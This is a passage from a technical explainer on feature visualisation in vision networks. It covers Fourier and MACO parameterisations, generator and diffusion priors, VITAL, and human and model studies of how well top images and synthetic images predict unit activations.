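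For most of the images in *Feature Visualization*, the program ran 2,560 steps. In each step, it shifted the picture by up to 16 pixels, scaled it by up to 5%, rotated it by up to 5 degrees and shifted it again by up to 8 pixels. The researchers chose these ranges, which favour patterns that tolerate small movements, so a channel that detects fine stripes at one precise angle could get a misleadingly vague picture.

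### The decorrelated Fourier basis

Smoothing and random shifts change what counts as a good image. Olah and colleagues also changed the coordinates of the search. Their program adjusts the image's Fourier coefficients, the strengths of the waves that make it up, instead of its pixels.

In natural photographs, neighbouring pixels tend to have similar values, so broad waves are much stronger than fine ones. The method builds this into the coordinates. It stores an adjustable number $z_f$ for each frequency $f$ and multiplies it by a fixed weight $w_f$, which is large for broad waves and small for fine ones:

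$$x=\mathcal{F}^{-1}(w\odot z).$$

Here $\mathcal{F}^{-1}$ is the inverse Fourier transform, which adds the waves up into an image, and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. Let $g_f$ be the gradient of the score with respect to the wave's actual strength, $w_fz_f$. By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to $z_f$ is $w_fg_f$. A step of size $\eta$ therefore changes the wave's strength by

$$\eta\,w_f^2\,g_f .$$

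If two waves have equal gradients, one with weight 1 moves 100 times as far as one with weight 0.1. With the optimiser Adam, which many programs use, the ratio is closer to 10 because Adam gives all coordinates steps of similar size.

The method treats colour similarly. A pixel's red, green and blue values usually rise and fall together, so the program measures their correlations in the training images and searches in uncorrelated colour coordinates.

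Unlike a penalty, a change of coordinates, which mathematicians call preconditioning, leaves the score of every image unchanged. It can still lead the search to a different local maximum when the function has many. A fine pattern can still form if the gradient consistently points towards it.

Olah and colleagues weren't sure whether the new coordinates only make the search faster or also steer it towards more natural images. Ordinary ascent kept improving with exponentially more steps, which suggests that it was just slow. But the Fourier basis also reduced high-frequency patterns when used without other remedies, which suggests that it does steer the search towards more natural images. In either case, the search is biased from the start towards the colours and broad shapes of typical photographs.

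The Fourier basis combined with random transformations became the standard method after 2017. It works well on older networks such as VGG but poorly on many newer ones. Fel and colleagues used it to make ten images for each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes with a vision transformer, and averaged the strength of each frequency. The images had far more high-frequency energy than real photographs. They didn't see this excess with older networks.

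### Fixed magnitudes

Their own method, MACO, makes the excess impossible. Each wave in an image has a magnitude, which says how strong it is, and a phase, which says where its crests lie. In the notation of complex numbers, its coefficient is $re^{i\varphi}$, with magnitude $r$ and phase $\varphi$. MACO sets every $r$ to its average over a collection of photographs such as ImageNet and lets gradient ascent change only the phases:

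$$\varphi^*=\underset{\varphi}{\operatorname{argmax}}\;\mathbb{E}_\tau\big[s\big(\tau(\mathcal{F}^{-1}(re^{i\varphi}))\big)\big].$$

The search can shift each wave but can't change its magnitude. This halves the number of values to adjust and fixes the image's norm, because the sum of the squared pixel values depends only on the magnitudes. MACO therefore fixes the energy at each frequency, whereas Erhan and colleagues' 2009 condition fixed only the image's total energy.

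Fel and colleagues left the phases free because people recognise objects mainly by phase. The only random transformations they needed were added noise and crops that cover about a quarter of the image on average.

They compared MACO with the Fourier method on class logits, using 500 images for each network. They tested whether six other classifiers would assign the images to the intended class. For images made with ResNetV2, these classifiers did so for 82 to 97% of MACO's images and 20 to 64% of the Fourier images. They also measured the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of two sets of images in a network's feature space. A lower FID means the sets are more similar. For a vision transformer, the FID from real photographs was 242 with MACO and 258 with the Fourier method. For ResNetV2 the two values were close, at 313 with MACO and 318 with the Fourier method.

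MACO's random transformations make its images look more natural but lower the activation it is meant to maximise. When Fel and colleagues removed both transformations in an ablation, the logit more than doubled, from 5.05 to 11.7, while the FID worsened from 208 to 325.

The fixed magnitudes can also hide what a channel detects. The best image for a detector of fine, regular stripes would have most of its energy in a few frequencies, and MACO can't produce such an image. Fel and colleagues acknowledge that an informative image may have to depart from the natural spectrum.

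In *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features*, Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto (2025) identified the six neurons that contributed most to a prediction and used MACO to maximise the sum of their activations. They tested whether the resulting images preserved what had driven the prediction. Top-1 accuracy was 92% for the convolutional network ResNet-50 but only 11% for a vision transformer. The transformer's accuracy rose to 99% when they maximised features from a sparse autoencoder instead of neurons. A sparse autoencoder is an added network that rewrites a layer's activations as a list with few active entries. MACO may therefore fail because single neurons are poor targets, even when the search itself works.

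### Learned generators

A stronger restriction is to search only among the outputs of an image generator, as Nguyen and others did in 2016. A generator $G$ is a second network that turns a list of numbers, the code $c$, into a picture. Gradient ascent adjusts the code instead of the pixels:

$$c^*=\underset{c}{\operatorname{argmax}}\;s(G(c)).$$

The generator has learned from photographs what objects, lighting and backgrounds look like, so every image it produces looks fairly realistic. According to *Feature Visualization*, learned priors of this kind give the most photorealistic images. But it's often unclear which parts of an image come from the network under study and which from the prior.

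Bladon and Bent (2026) point out in *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* that if a generator has learned to draw faces, a face in the synthesised image may reflect the generator's training rather than the unit's preference. Suppose a unit responds to two dark spots above a horizontal bar. A generator trained on portraits could raise the unit's score only by drawing a face, and the picture would make the unit look like a face detector.

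### Several images for one channel

All these methods normally return one image per run, and that image can show only part of what a channel detects or mix several things together. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016), in *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, explain how this mixing happens with the "bell pepper" class. Red and green peppers, whole or cut open, can all raise the score, so different parts of the image may develop into fragments of different peppers.

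Starting again from new noise is the obvious answer, but as Erhan and colleagues found in 2009, different starting points often lead to much the same pattern. *Feature Visualization* describes a more direct approach, in which the program makes several images at once and rewards them for being different. It computes the Gram matrix $G_a$ of a layer's activations for each image $a$, as in style transfer, and adds this diversity term to the objective:

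$$C=-\sum_a\sum_{b\neq a}\frac{\operatorname{vec}(G_a)\cdot\operatorname{vec}(G_b)}{\lVert\operatorname{vec}(G_a)\rVert\,\lVert\operatorname{vec}(G_b)\rVert}.$$

The operation vec flattens a matrix into a vector, and the fraction is the cosine of the angle between two such vectors. For maps after ReLU, each cosine lies between 0 and 1. Four images form twelve ordered pairs, so $C$ ranges from −12, when all the matrices are proportional, to 0.

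This is how Olah and colleagues corrected their first impression of the unit that seemed to detect the tops of dogs' heads. Some of the diverse images had no eyes, and one had edges that curved upwards instead of downwards, but all had a fur texture. For another unit, the term produced several types of ball, and for a third, cats and foxes but also cars.

Pushing the images to differ from one another can add unrelated details, such as eyes. It also doesn't sort the images into natural groups, so footballs and golf balls may appear blended instead of in separate images.

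Nguyen and colleagues' 2016 method takes the groups from real images. To study a hidden unit, they:

1. collect the 1,000 images, or image patches, that activate it most in ImageNet's validation set;
2. record the activations of a layer for each image, for example 4,096 numbers in a fully connected layer;
3. compress each list to 50 numbers and then to a point on a two-dimensional map, where similar images lie close together;
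4. divide the map into clusters, ten in their main examples;
5. average the 15 images nearest the centre of each cluster, pixel by pixel;
6. start gradient ascent from each average, with total variation and jitter as regularisers.

For a unit in a convolutional layer, step 2 records the values of all the layer's channels at one position. For a class neuron, the images in step 1 are the roughly 1,300 training photographs of the class. Averages of 15 images worked better than single images or averages of 50 or more.

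The resulting pictures are easier to interpret. The bell peppers separate into red, yellow and green, and some pictures for the "grocery store" neuron show rows of produce while another shows a shop front. The network classified some of the produce pictures as a fruit, such as "fig", rather than as "grocery store". In hidden layers, units nearer the output had more varied facets.

However, much of the colour and layout comes from the starting image, which is derived from photographs. The researcher also chooses the number of facets. With ten clusters, the method produces ten facets, even for a unit that detects only one thing.

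Synthetic images also often contain many copies of the same fragment, such as several ostrich heads without bodies. A channel's score encourages this, because both the mean and S add up over positions and each further copy raises the total. Nguyen and colleagues reduced the repetition by first making a blurry image with a single object in the middle and then refining the centre more than the edges. A dataset image of one ostrich and a synthetic image full of ostrich heads both come from maximising the same score, but under different restrictions, so the first is not a failed version of the second.

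### Matching real activations instead of maximising

To deal with repetition, *VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) looks for an image whose activations have the same distribution as those of real images, instead of maximising the score. A picture with thirty ostrich heads would match poorly because it would give some channels far more high values than any photograph does.

For a class, VITAL's program takes 50 random photographs of that class as references. For a unit inside the network, it cuts the training images into patches and takes the 50 patches with the highest mean activation, each from a different image, so VITAL is partly a top-k method.

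To compare two distributions, it sorts them. Suppose a channel has the values 5, 1 and 3 on the synthetic image and 0, 4 and 2 on a reference. The program pairs the largest with the largest and so on, which gives the synthetic values the targets 4, 0 and 2. The loss is the mean squared difference,

$$\frac{(5-4)^2+(1-0)^2+(3-2)^2}{3}=1,$$

and gradient descent changes the image to reduce it. With several references, the program averages their sorted values first. It repeats this for every channel in a few chosen layers. Sorting ignores positions, so the image can have a different layout from the references. Weak penalties on total variation and on the norm remain as minor additions.

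For inner units, matching the activations alone would also copy irrelevant content. A unit that detects animals' ears may have grass in many of its reference patches. The program therefore multiplies each activation by a relevance score and matches the products. The score estimates how much that activation contributed to the target unit.

Görgün and colleagues tested VITAL's class images on ResNet-50. They checked whether CLIP, a separate model that matches images with text, picked the correct class name for each image. The table also includes DeepInversion, an earlier method that uses feature statistics too but works only for classes.

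| Images | Correct according to ResNet-50 | FID | Correct according to CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourier | 21.3% | 422 | 6.7% |
| MACO | 29.4% | 361 | 12.9% |
| DeepInversion | 100% | 36 | 29.9% |
| VITAL | 99.9% | 59 | 66.6% |
| Real photographs | | | 69.1% |

The Fourier method and MACO maximise the class's logit, yet ResNet-50 assigned most of their images to other classes. Evidently, raising one logit often raises another even more. VITAL's good FID is less surprising, since FID here compares ResNet-50 features, which VITAL matches directly. CLIP gives a more independent measure, but only of whether an image looks like its class. VITAL begins with photographs of the class, so a high score doesn't show that ResNet-50 uses everything in the picture.

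The results for 90 inner units of ResNet-50 are more relevant to channels. Görgün and colleagues compared the activations from synthetic images with those from each unit's 50 strongest real images. Their measure, the area under the curve (AUC), is the probability that a random synthetic image activates the unit more than a random one of those real images. It was 0.56 for VITAL, 0.31 for the Fourier method and 0.26 for MACO. The Fourier method and MACO both try to maximise activation, yet their images usually activated the unit less than the real ones did. One possible reason is that these two methods optimise enlarged crops, so the pattern may be too small when the unit receives the whole image.

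VITAL's images of complex scenes, such as the one for "ambulance", are hard to recognise, and its "Persian cat" has an unrealistic structure because matching distributions loses local detail. The 58 participants in VITAL's study were also less confident about the images for inner units. VITAL takes about 40 seconds to make a class image and two to three minutes for an inner unit, compared with 23 to 28 seconds for MACO.

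### Sampling images with a diffusion prior

Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, also give up the search for a single best image. They ask how natural images would have to be redistributed for a unit's average score to reach a chosen level. Let $p(x)$ be the probability of image $x$ among natural images and $s(x)$ its score. They look for the distribution $q$ that stays as close as possible to $p$ while its average score is at least $m$:

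$$\min_q\;\sum_x q(x)\log\frac{q(x)}{p(x)}\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad \sum_x q(x)s(x)\ge m .$$

The sum on the left is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far $q$ is from $p$. (For continuous images, integrals replace the sums.) A Lagrange multiplier $\beta$ for the score and another, $\lambda$, for the condition that the probabilities add up to 1 give

$$\log\frac{q(x)}{p(x)}+1-\beta s(x)-\lambda=0
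\qquad\Longrightarrow\qquad
q(x)=\frac{p(x)\,e^{\beta s(x)}}{Z},$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Every image keeps some of its natural probability, and a higher score multiplies it by a larger factor.

A case with three images shows the effect. Choose $\beta$ so that each extra point of score makes an image ten times as likely:

| Image | $p$ | Score | $p\,e^{\beta s}$ | $q$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
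| Common | 0.90 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.32 |
| Less common | 0.09 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.32 |
| Rare | 0.01 | 2 | 1.0 | 0.36 |

The average score rises from 0.11 to 1.04, but all three images still occur. Activation maximisation would return only the rare image, and this method would do the same if $\beta$ grew without limit.

Choosing images above a score threshold, as a top-k list does, gives a distribution that is at least as far from $p$ as $q$ is when both have the same average score. This is because $q$ is defined as the distribution with the smallest divergence from $p$ for that average.

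The framework also explains what a regulariser does. Maximising $s(x)-\lambda R(x)$, where $R$ is a penalty and $\lambda$ now its weight, means finding the peak of a distribution proportional to

$$e^{s(x)}\,e^{-\lambda R(x)} .$$

The penalty therefore acts as a rough model of natural images. If $R$ is total variation, smooth images are probable under this model. The most probable image under a distribution can also be very different from a typical one. For example, if 150,528 pixel values each follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, the most probable image is all zeros, but a typical image has a norm of about 388.

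Nobody has a formula for $p$, so Zhou and colleagues use a diffusion model, which turns noise into an image by removing a little noise at each of many steps. At each step, they compute the gradient of the unit's score on the model's current estimate of the finished image and shift the image slightly in that direction. Different noise gives different images, so they can produce a set of examples for one unit.

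Zhou and colleagues tested the method on DINOv3, a large vision model, using 100 features from a sparse autoencoder variant. They compared it with MACO and with DiffExplainer, which searches for a text prompt that makes an image generator activate the feature. They tuned all three methods to reach similar activations. QualiCLIP and NRQM are automatic ratings of image quality, where higher is better.

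| Method | Mean activation | QualiCLIP | NRQM |
|---|---|---|---|
| MACO | 16.51 | 0.42 | 4.49 |
| DiffExplainer | 15.34 | 0.33 | 6.75 |
| KL-minimal | 16.20 | 0.58 | 6.78 |

The new method clearly beat MACO on both ratings, but its lead over DiffExplainer on NRQM was negligible. Four human raters also found its images clearer. A diffusion model learns to make good-looking pictures, so high ratings are unsurprising and don't show that the pictures explain the feature correctly.

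Zhou and colleagues state their prior explicitly, but they acknowledge that, as with earlier generators, it may favour natural-looking images and miss unnatural patterns to which the model responds. Their method is slower than MACO and needs more memory. They didn't test it on convolutional channels, although any differentiable score, including S, could replace $s$.

### Higher scores and clearer pictures

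Bladon and Bent applied gradient ascent to TRIBE v2, a model of the human brain. It predicts brain-scan responses at about 20,000 points on the cortex from the internal activations of a video network. They maximised the average predicted activation of a brain region minus the average over the rest of the cortex. They used a Fourier basis without a learned generator and started five searches for each of seven regions.

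For the fusiform face area, a region that responds strongly to faces, the searches produced images with eyes, noses and mouths. The main synthetic image looked much less like a face than a photograph of one did, but its predicted activation was about four times as high (0.339 compared with 0.080). A drawing of a face reached 0.039 and random noise −0.020.

This comparison used only one photograph, and Bladon and Bent didn't select it for a high score. VITAL's test compared synthetic images with the 50 strongest images from a large dataset, and those made by maximisation usually scored lower. A synthetic image can easily score higher than an ordinary example of a pattern without scoring higher than the best ones. The brain result is also a prediction, since nobody viewed the images in a scanner.

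The restrictions on the search affected the picture more than the score. Allowing colour left the predicted activation almost unchanged, at 0.343, but covered the face with fine pink and teal texture. In another test, the program began at low resolution and added finer detail later. The ratio of the face region's activation to the average of the other regions rose from 3.6 to 13.3, probably because the search had to form broad shapes before it could add fine texture.

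Among the five searches for the face region, the image with the highest activation wasn't clearly the most face-like. Bladon and Bent therefore recommend looking at several runs and choosing a representative image by eye instead of taking the one with the highest score. But a person who picks the clearest face for a region already known to respond to faces is partly selecting for what they expect to see. Bladon and Bent's figure shows all five results for each region, but they replaced one of the face images with the clearest face their program had ever produced.

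## What people can predict from the images

If a set of images explains a channel, people who have studied them should be able to predict how the channel will respond to a new image. Several research groups have run experiments based on this idea, partly to find out whether real or synthetic images explain more.

### Causes and correlates

Real images are easier to obtain than synthetic ones, but *Feature Visualization* justifies using synthetic ones on the grounds that optimisation separates the causes of a response from things that merely accompany those causes in the dataset. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, illustrate the problem with a unit that detects feathers. Its top photographs would probably show whole birds, and a viewer couldn't tell whether the unit responds to the feathers, the beaks, the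 claws or the blue sky. Gradient ascent doesn't favour drawing a beak unless beaks raise the score.

This advantage shrinks as the regulariser gets stronger. *Feature Visualization* places the methods on a scale from unregularised images to dataset images. Unregularised images avoid misleading correlations but have little to do with real use. Images from a learned generator are close to the dataset end and may well include the beak again.

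Dataset images show the variety of things that activate a unit, and they are the kind of input the network has to handle in practice. A researcher can also look at images from the middle of the ranking to see what activates the unit a little, whereas optimisation usually gives one extremely positive example and perhaps a very negative one.

Both arguments are plausible, but they don't tell us how much a person learns from either kind of image.

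### Telling strong images from weak ones

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, measured how well people could use images to predict the activations of channels inside a network. As far as they knew, nobody had measured this before. In each trial, a participant saw two photographs in the centre of a screen, one with a very high score for a channel and one with a very low score. Nine reference images that strongly activated the channel appeared on one side, and nine with the lowest scores appeared on the other. The participant chose the central photograph they thought also activated the channel strongly, rated their confidence from 1 to 3, and then saw the right answer. Guessing would be correct half the time.

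The experiment used Inception V1, also called GoogLeNet, which has nine blocks of layers, each with four parallel branches that use different kernel sizes or pooling. It tested 36 randomly chosen channels, one from each branch of each block, and nine channels hand-picked for their clear visualisations. The photographs came from ImageNet's validation set, and the synthetic images came from the 2017 Fourier method with its diversity term.

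A channel's score was the mean of its map before ReLU, not S, so the low-scoring images could be ones that suppress the channel rather than just lack its pattern.

Ten people familiar with convolutional networks took part. They answered 82 ± 4% of trials correctly with synthetic references and 92 ± 2% with natural references (margins are two standard errors). Without references, they were close to chance. On correct trials, they were also about 3.7 seconds faster with natural images than with synthetic ones, and they chose the highest confidence rating much more often.

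Since guessing already gives 50%, these percentages look better than they are. Suppose a participant knows the answer in a share $g$ of the trials and guesses in the rest. The accuracy is then

$$a=g+\frac{1-g}{2},\qquad\text{so}\qquad g=2a-1 .$$

Under this simple model, participants knew the answer in 84% of trials with natural images and in 64% with synthetic ones.

A second experiment had 23 participants, of whom 13 had no background in the field, and 80 randomly chosen channels. The laypeople did about as well as the experts. This time Borowski and colleagues also varied how many reference images they showed:

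| Reference images | Natural | Synthetic |
|---|---|---|
| One strong image | 73 ± 4% | 64 ± 5% |
| Nine strong and nine weak images | 91 ± 3% | 72 ± 4% |

Publications often show a single synthetic image per channel. By the formula above, 64% accuracy with such an image means that people could work out the answer from it in only 28% of trials.

The second row repeats the layout of the first experiment. The result for natural images barely changed, but the result for synthetic images fell from 82% to 72%. Sixty of the 80 channels and many of the participants were new. The second experiment also had no hand-picked channels, but this can't explain much of the drop because hand-picking had made only a small difference in the first experiment. The 82% is therefore less stable than its margin suggests.

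Some channels were much easier to predict from one kind of image than from the other. For one channel, only four of ten participants were right with synthetic references, but nine were right with natural ones. For another, participants did better with synthetic references. Ten participants is a small sample, but these differences are some reason to look at both kinds of image. Borowski and colleagues also admit that participants' correct choices often surprised them, and that they couldn't explain how participants had made them.

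They considered the objection that natural references have an unfair advantage when the test images are natural too. They answer that people mostly want to explain how networks treat natural inputs. That is a good answer to the question of which images are more useful, but it doesn't settle the argument about causes. A participant who wrongly thinks that the feather unit detects beaks will still choose the photograph of the bird and get the trial right, because feathers and beaks appear together in the test images just as they do in the reference images.

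The synthetic images also usually activated the channels about ten times as strongly as the photographs did. When Borowski and colleagues stopped the optimisation early to match the photographs' activations, the images hardly resembled anything meaningful. In VITAL's later test on ResNet-50, images from the same method usually activated a unit less than its best photographs did, possibly because the method's settings had been tuned on GoogLeNet.

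### Covering part of an image

In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) asked people to predict how covering part of an image would affect a channel's activation, to test whether they had learned what causes it. The researchers took a photograph that strongly activated a channel of Inception V1 and made two copies, each with one square region covered in that region's average colour. They placed the square where it reduced the activation most in one copy and where it left the activation highest in the other. Participants had to say which copy activated the channel more.

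If one square covers the wing and the other covers the head, someone who mistakes a feather channel for a beak channel will choose the wrong copy.

The experiment used 18 channels, two from each of the nine blocks. Each of the five conditions had 50 online participants, and every participant answered 18 main trials. One group saw nine synthetic references, a second saw nine natural ones, and a third saw a mixture. A fourth saw natural images blurred everywhere except in the region that most affected the channel, and the fifth saw no references. The researchers also calculated how well some simple rules would do without references.

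| Information used | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Synthetic references | 67 ± 4% |
| Natural, mixed or blurred references | 66–67% |
| No references | 60 ± 3% |
| Rule: choose the copy whose main object is less covered | 63% |
| Rule: choose the copy whose square hides the more uniform region | 63% |

Participants who saw no reference images still did better than chance, presumably because covering the main object of a photograph tends to lower the activation. Every kind of reference image improved performance significantly over having none, but the kinds did not differ significantly from each other. Synthetic images were only about four percentage points better than a rule that ignores the channel.

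The experiment found no sign of the causal advantage that optimisation is supposed to have. Natural images also lost the ten-point lead they had in the earlier test. That may be because part of the lead came from general resemblance between photographs, which doesn't help people choose between two copies of the same photograph. But the two experiments differ in other ways too. For example, this one included no low-scoring references.

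The low accuracy is partly due to the task. Each square was 90 pixels wide, 40% of the width of the image, so a single square could hide both the feathers and the beak. The two squares could also overlap. Participants tended to do better when the two copies differed more in activation, which suggests that some trials were hard because the difference was small. Inattention is an unlikely explanation, because the two lead researchers took the test and scored only 1 to 6% better than the online participants.

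Zimmermann and colleagues also repeated the main 2020 comparison online, using some of the original channels, and again found natural images more informative. The advantage of natural images in telling strongly activating photographs from weakly activating ones therefore doesn't depend on a laboratory setting.

### Newer and larger networks

All of these results come from GoogLeNet, a network from 2014. Larger networks may be easier to explain, because with more units a network may not have to represent several features with the same unit, and because networks trained on more data make decisions more like those of people.

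In 2023, Zimmermann and colleagues tested this with nine networks, ranging from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million parameters, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million. Two were trained on 400 million images instead of ImageNet's roughly one million, and one was trained to resist adversarial attacks. Participants again had to tell a strongly activating photograph from a weakly activating one, with nine reference images of each kind. The study tested 84 random units per network and collected 30 answers for each unit in each condition. It gathered more than 130,000 responses, of which 76,000 passed the quality checks.

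With natural reference images, people answered correctly about 80% of the time for every network. Most differences between networks were not significant, and people did slightly worse on the newest designs, ConvNeXt and the vision transformer, than on GoogLeNet. The networks' accuracy on ImageNet ranged from about 60% to 85% and had no visible relation to how well people did with natural images. With synthetic images, people did worse on the more accurate networks.

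The study could easily have missed small differences, because Zimmermann and colleagues chose the number of units to detect a gap of ten percentage points, which they regarded as the smallest of practical importance. They can still rule out, with some confidence, a large benefit from scale.

They also took more care with the synthetic images than earlier studies. For each unit, their program searched for the largest diversity weight at which the images still activated the unit at least as strongly as any photograph in the dataset. Natural images were still more helpful for every network on which they tested both kinds. They left the vision transformers out of this comparison because they found no satisfactory way to make synthetic images for them. Synthetic images gave much better results for the network trained against adversarial attacks than for its ordinary version, which fits the idea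 that high-frequency patterns are part of the problem. Even for the adversarially trained network, though, natural images gave much better results than synthetic ones.

Zimmermann and colleagues call the share of correct answers a unit's interpretability score. The score measures less than its name implies, because the task involves only the unit's own activations, whereas ablation tests the unit's effect on the output. A high score shows that people can recognise the images that activate the channel, but they may still have no idea how the network uses the channel.

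### Less extreme photographs

The test photographs in these experiments came from the far ends of the ranking. In the 2020 experiment, the strongly activating one ranked between 91st and 110th out of 50,000. To see how much people understood about less extreme responses, Zimmermann and colleagues kept the same references and drew the test photographs from the 99th, 95th and 85th percentiles of a unit's activations. They did this for ResNet-50 and for a version of it trained on the larger dataset.

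Accuracy with natural references dropped sharply at the 99th percentile and kept falling after that. With synthetic references, it was already close to chance there. Images at that percentile are still unusual, since only about 12,800 of the 1.28 million images in ImageNet's training set score higher.

For example, suppose a channel responds very strongly to grass and somewhat less strongly to car wheels. The references and the strong photographs at the top of the ranking all show grass, so someone who has learned "grass" gets every trial right. Slightly lower down, half of the strong photographs show wheels, so the same person has to guess in half the trials and their accuracy falls to 75%.

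Zimmermann and colleagues checked whether the harder task was unfair because the references and the test photographs reflected different kinds of behaviour in a unit. They found that the distribution of a unit's activations had a single peak and tapered off smoothly, with no second peak at the high end, and concluded that both sets of images probably reflected the same kind of behaviour. The check is useful but not conclusive, because photographs of grass and wheels can have overlapping scores, and the two groups would then merge into one smooth curve.

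Units that people found easy to predict at extreme activations weren't necessarily easy at less extreme ones. A researcher therefore can't use the test at the extremes to pick out units that people understand more fully.

### Measuring interpretability without people

Zimmermann and colleagues estimate that testing all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units on people would take more than 200,000 responses and cost about 25,000 dollars. They released their data, including the images and answers for 767 units, so that others could develop an automatic measure and perhaps train networks to do well on it.

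They tested two possible predictors of how well people understand a unit. The first was whether its activation map had one clear peak, which they expected to help viewers see which part of the image mattered. They found no reliable relationship. So although the ratio $M^2/S$ helps with choosing a crop, this result gives no reason to expect that it also identifies the channels that people understand. The second predictor was sparseness, on the theory that a unit that responds to very few images detects something specific. It didn't predict people's accuracy either.

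Researchers can also give the test to a model. In *From Activation to Intervention*, Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5.6-Terra, an OpenAI model that accepts images and text. The units were features from sparse autoencoders they had trained on two vision transformers, DINOv3 and SigLIP 2.

The test pairs make it harder to succeed by relying on general resemblance. The two photographs in a pair had to be more alike, in the transformer's overall representation, than 99% of random pairs, but the feature's activation on one had to be less than 15% of its activation on the other. A pair might show two similar birds, only one of which has white tail feathers. Each combination of dataset and transformer had 1,000 features, with five pairs each.

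### Explanations that include an intervention

Gu and colleagues used these pairs to compare kinds of explanation. Besides top images and bottom images (those with the lowest activation), they tried pictures that show what happens when the feature becomes weaker or stronger.

To make these pictures, they start from a real photograph. The transformer represents each patch $p$ of the photograph as a vector $h_p$. Let $z_{p,k}$ be the activation of feature $k$ on that patch, and $w_k$ the direction in which the feature moves the vector. The program changes the vector to

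$$h_p'=h_p+(\gamma-1)\,z_{p,k}\,w_k .$$

Setting $\gamma=1$ changes nothing, and setting $\gamma=0$ removes the feature's contribution. If the activation is 2 and $\gamma=4$, the program adds $6w_k$. It edits only the patches where the feature is most active, and a trained decoder then turns the vectors back into a picture. Ideally, the pictures differ only in what the feature represents.

This method is another way to separate causes from correlates. It keeps the accompanying details and changes one thing, whereas activation maximisation leaves them out by building an image from nothing. In one example, the top images all showed birds with pale tails, but the feature could also have been about the tail's position or flight. When the program strengthened the feature, the tail turned white.

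The table shows the percentage of pairs GPT-5.6-Terra got right for DINOv3. NABirds and CUB contain bird photographs, and Cars contains different models of car.

| Explanation | NABirds | CUB | Cars | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text description of the top images | 62.8 | 59.0 | 61.5 | 74.1 |
| Top images | 66.3 | 64.3 | 67.4 | 74.7 |
| Top images and interventions | 68.2 | 65.4 | 68.4 | 71.4 |
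| Top and bottom images | 73.0 | 70.3 | 73.2 | 76.9 |
| Top images, bottom images and interventions | 74.8 | 71.4 | 74.3 | 76.2 |

Interventions gave higher accuracy than top and bottom images in seven of the eight combinations of dataset and transformer. The average gain was one percentage point. With 5,000 pairs per combination, the standard error of a single accuracy is about 0.6 points, so the individual gains are uncertain, but their direction is fairly consistent.

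Adding bottom images to top images helped much more, by five points on average. Bottom images also take far less computation to find, because the search for the top images has already scored every image in the dataset. Borowski and colleagues also found that people tended to do better when they saw low-scoring references too, and some participants said they had relied on them to rule out the wrong photograph. Adding the images with the lowest mean pre-activation looks like the easiest way to improve a published set of top-k images for a channel.

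The interventions may help so little because they often fail. When Gu and colleagues fed the edited pictures back into the transformer, the feature's activation changed in the intended direction in only 64.4% of cases. They think this reflects the limits of current autoencoders and decoders. A more accurate decoder could make the pictures more informative.

It is unclear how much of this applies to people looking at convolutional channels. GPT-5.6-Terra may detect different things than a person would, and sparse autoencoder features are active on far fewer images than typical channels are. The test also left out features that often respond to backgrounds, and these features may be among the harder ones to explain.

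Gu and colleagues also tested whether a written description works as well as the images. On 200 features from NABirds, the model got 72.9% of pairs right when it was given the top images, bottom images and interventions, and 67.1% when it was given only a one-sentence description based on the same pictures. A short label such as "white tail feathers" is convenient for cataloguing units, but it is less useful for predicting a unit's responses than the images it is based on.

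## What the strongest responses leave out

Knowing where a function reaches its maximum reveals little about its other values. Between 0 and 1, $x$ and $x^9$ both have their minimum of 0 at $x=0$ and their maximum of 1 at $x=1$, but at $x=0.8$ they equal 0.8 and 0.13. If these were the scores of two units, a search for the best and worst inputs would return the same results for both, even though the first unit exceeds half its maximum on 50% of the inputs and the second on only 7%.

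### What the theorems rule out

*Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann et al., 2024) builds a series of theorems on this observation. It treats a unit as a function $f$ from images to numbers, with pixel values and outputs both between 0 and 1. An ideal visualisation gives the viewer the images that activate the unit most and least, along with its activation on each. The viewer can then use any rule to predict $f(x)$ for other images.

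A viewer who ignores the pictures and always guesses the midpoint between a unit's highest and lowest activation is never wrong by more than half the range. Geirhos and colleagues proved that no rule can guarantee a smaller error, even if the viewer knows that the unit belongs to a neural network. For any rule and any unit, some unit with the same visualisation makes the rule wrong by at least half the range on some image.

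The proof needs only two simple functions. In one dimension, they can be

$$f_1(x)=\max(0,\,2x-1),\qquad f_2(x)=\min(1,\,2x).$$

The function $f_1$ stays at 0 until $x=0.5$ and then rises to 1, while $f_2$ reaches 1 at $x=0.5$ and stays there. Both have a minimum at $x=0$ and a maximum at $x=1$, but their values at $x=0.5$ are 0 and 1, so any single prediction for that point is off by at least 0.5 for one of them. Tilting the flat stretches slightly would make these extremes unique. A network can easily compute both functions, since $f_1$ is a single ReLU unit and $f_2$ is $1-\max(0,1-2x)$.

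The table shows what a viewer can reliably predict from an ideal visualisation, given some additional knowledge about the unit.

| What the viewer knows about $f$ | Can they predict $f(x)$, even roughly? | Can they predict whether $f(x)$ is nearer the maximum or the minimum? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No | No |
| It is a neural network | No | No |
| It is a network that best fits some data distribution | No | No |
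| Its slope never exceeds a known limit L | No | Only if L is small |
| It consists of linear pieces | No | No |
| It only rises or only falls | No | No |
| It is convex | No | No |
| It is a weighted sum of several inputs plus a constant | No | No |
| It is a straight line in one input | Yes | Yes |
| It is constant | Yes | Yes |

A limit on the slope helps by restricting how sharply the function can turn. If the slope can't exceed 1, only a straight line gets from 0 to 1 over a distance of 1, so every value is known. A limit of 2 already allows both $f_1$ and $f_2$.

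The "No" for weighted sums is more surprising. Suppose an image has two pixels, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and one unit computes $x_1$ while another computes $1-x_2$. Both units output their maximum of 1 when the first pixel is white and the second is black, and both output 0 when the colours are swapped. But on an all-white image, the first unit outputs 1 and the second outputs 0.

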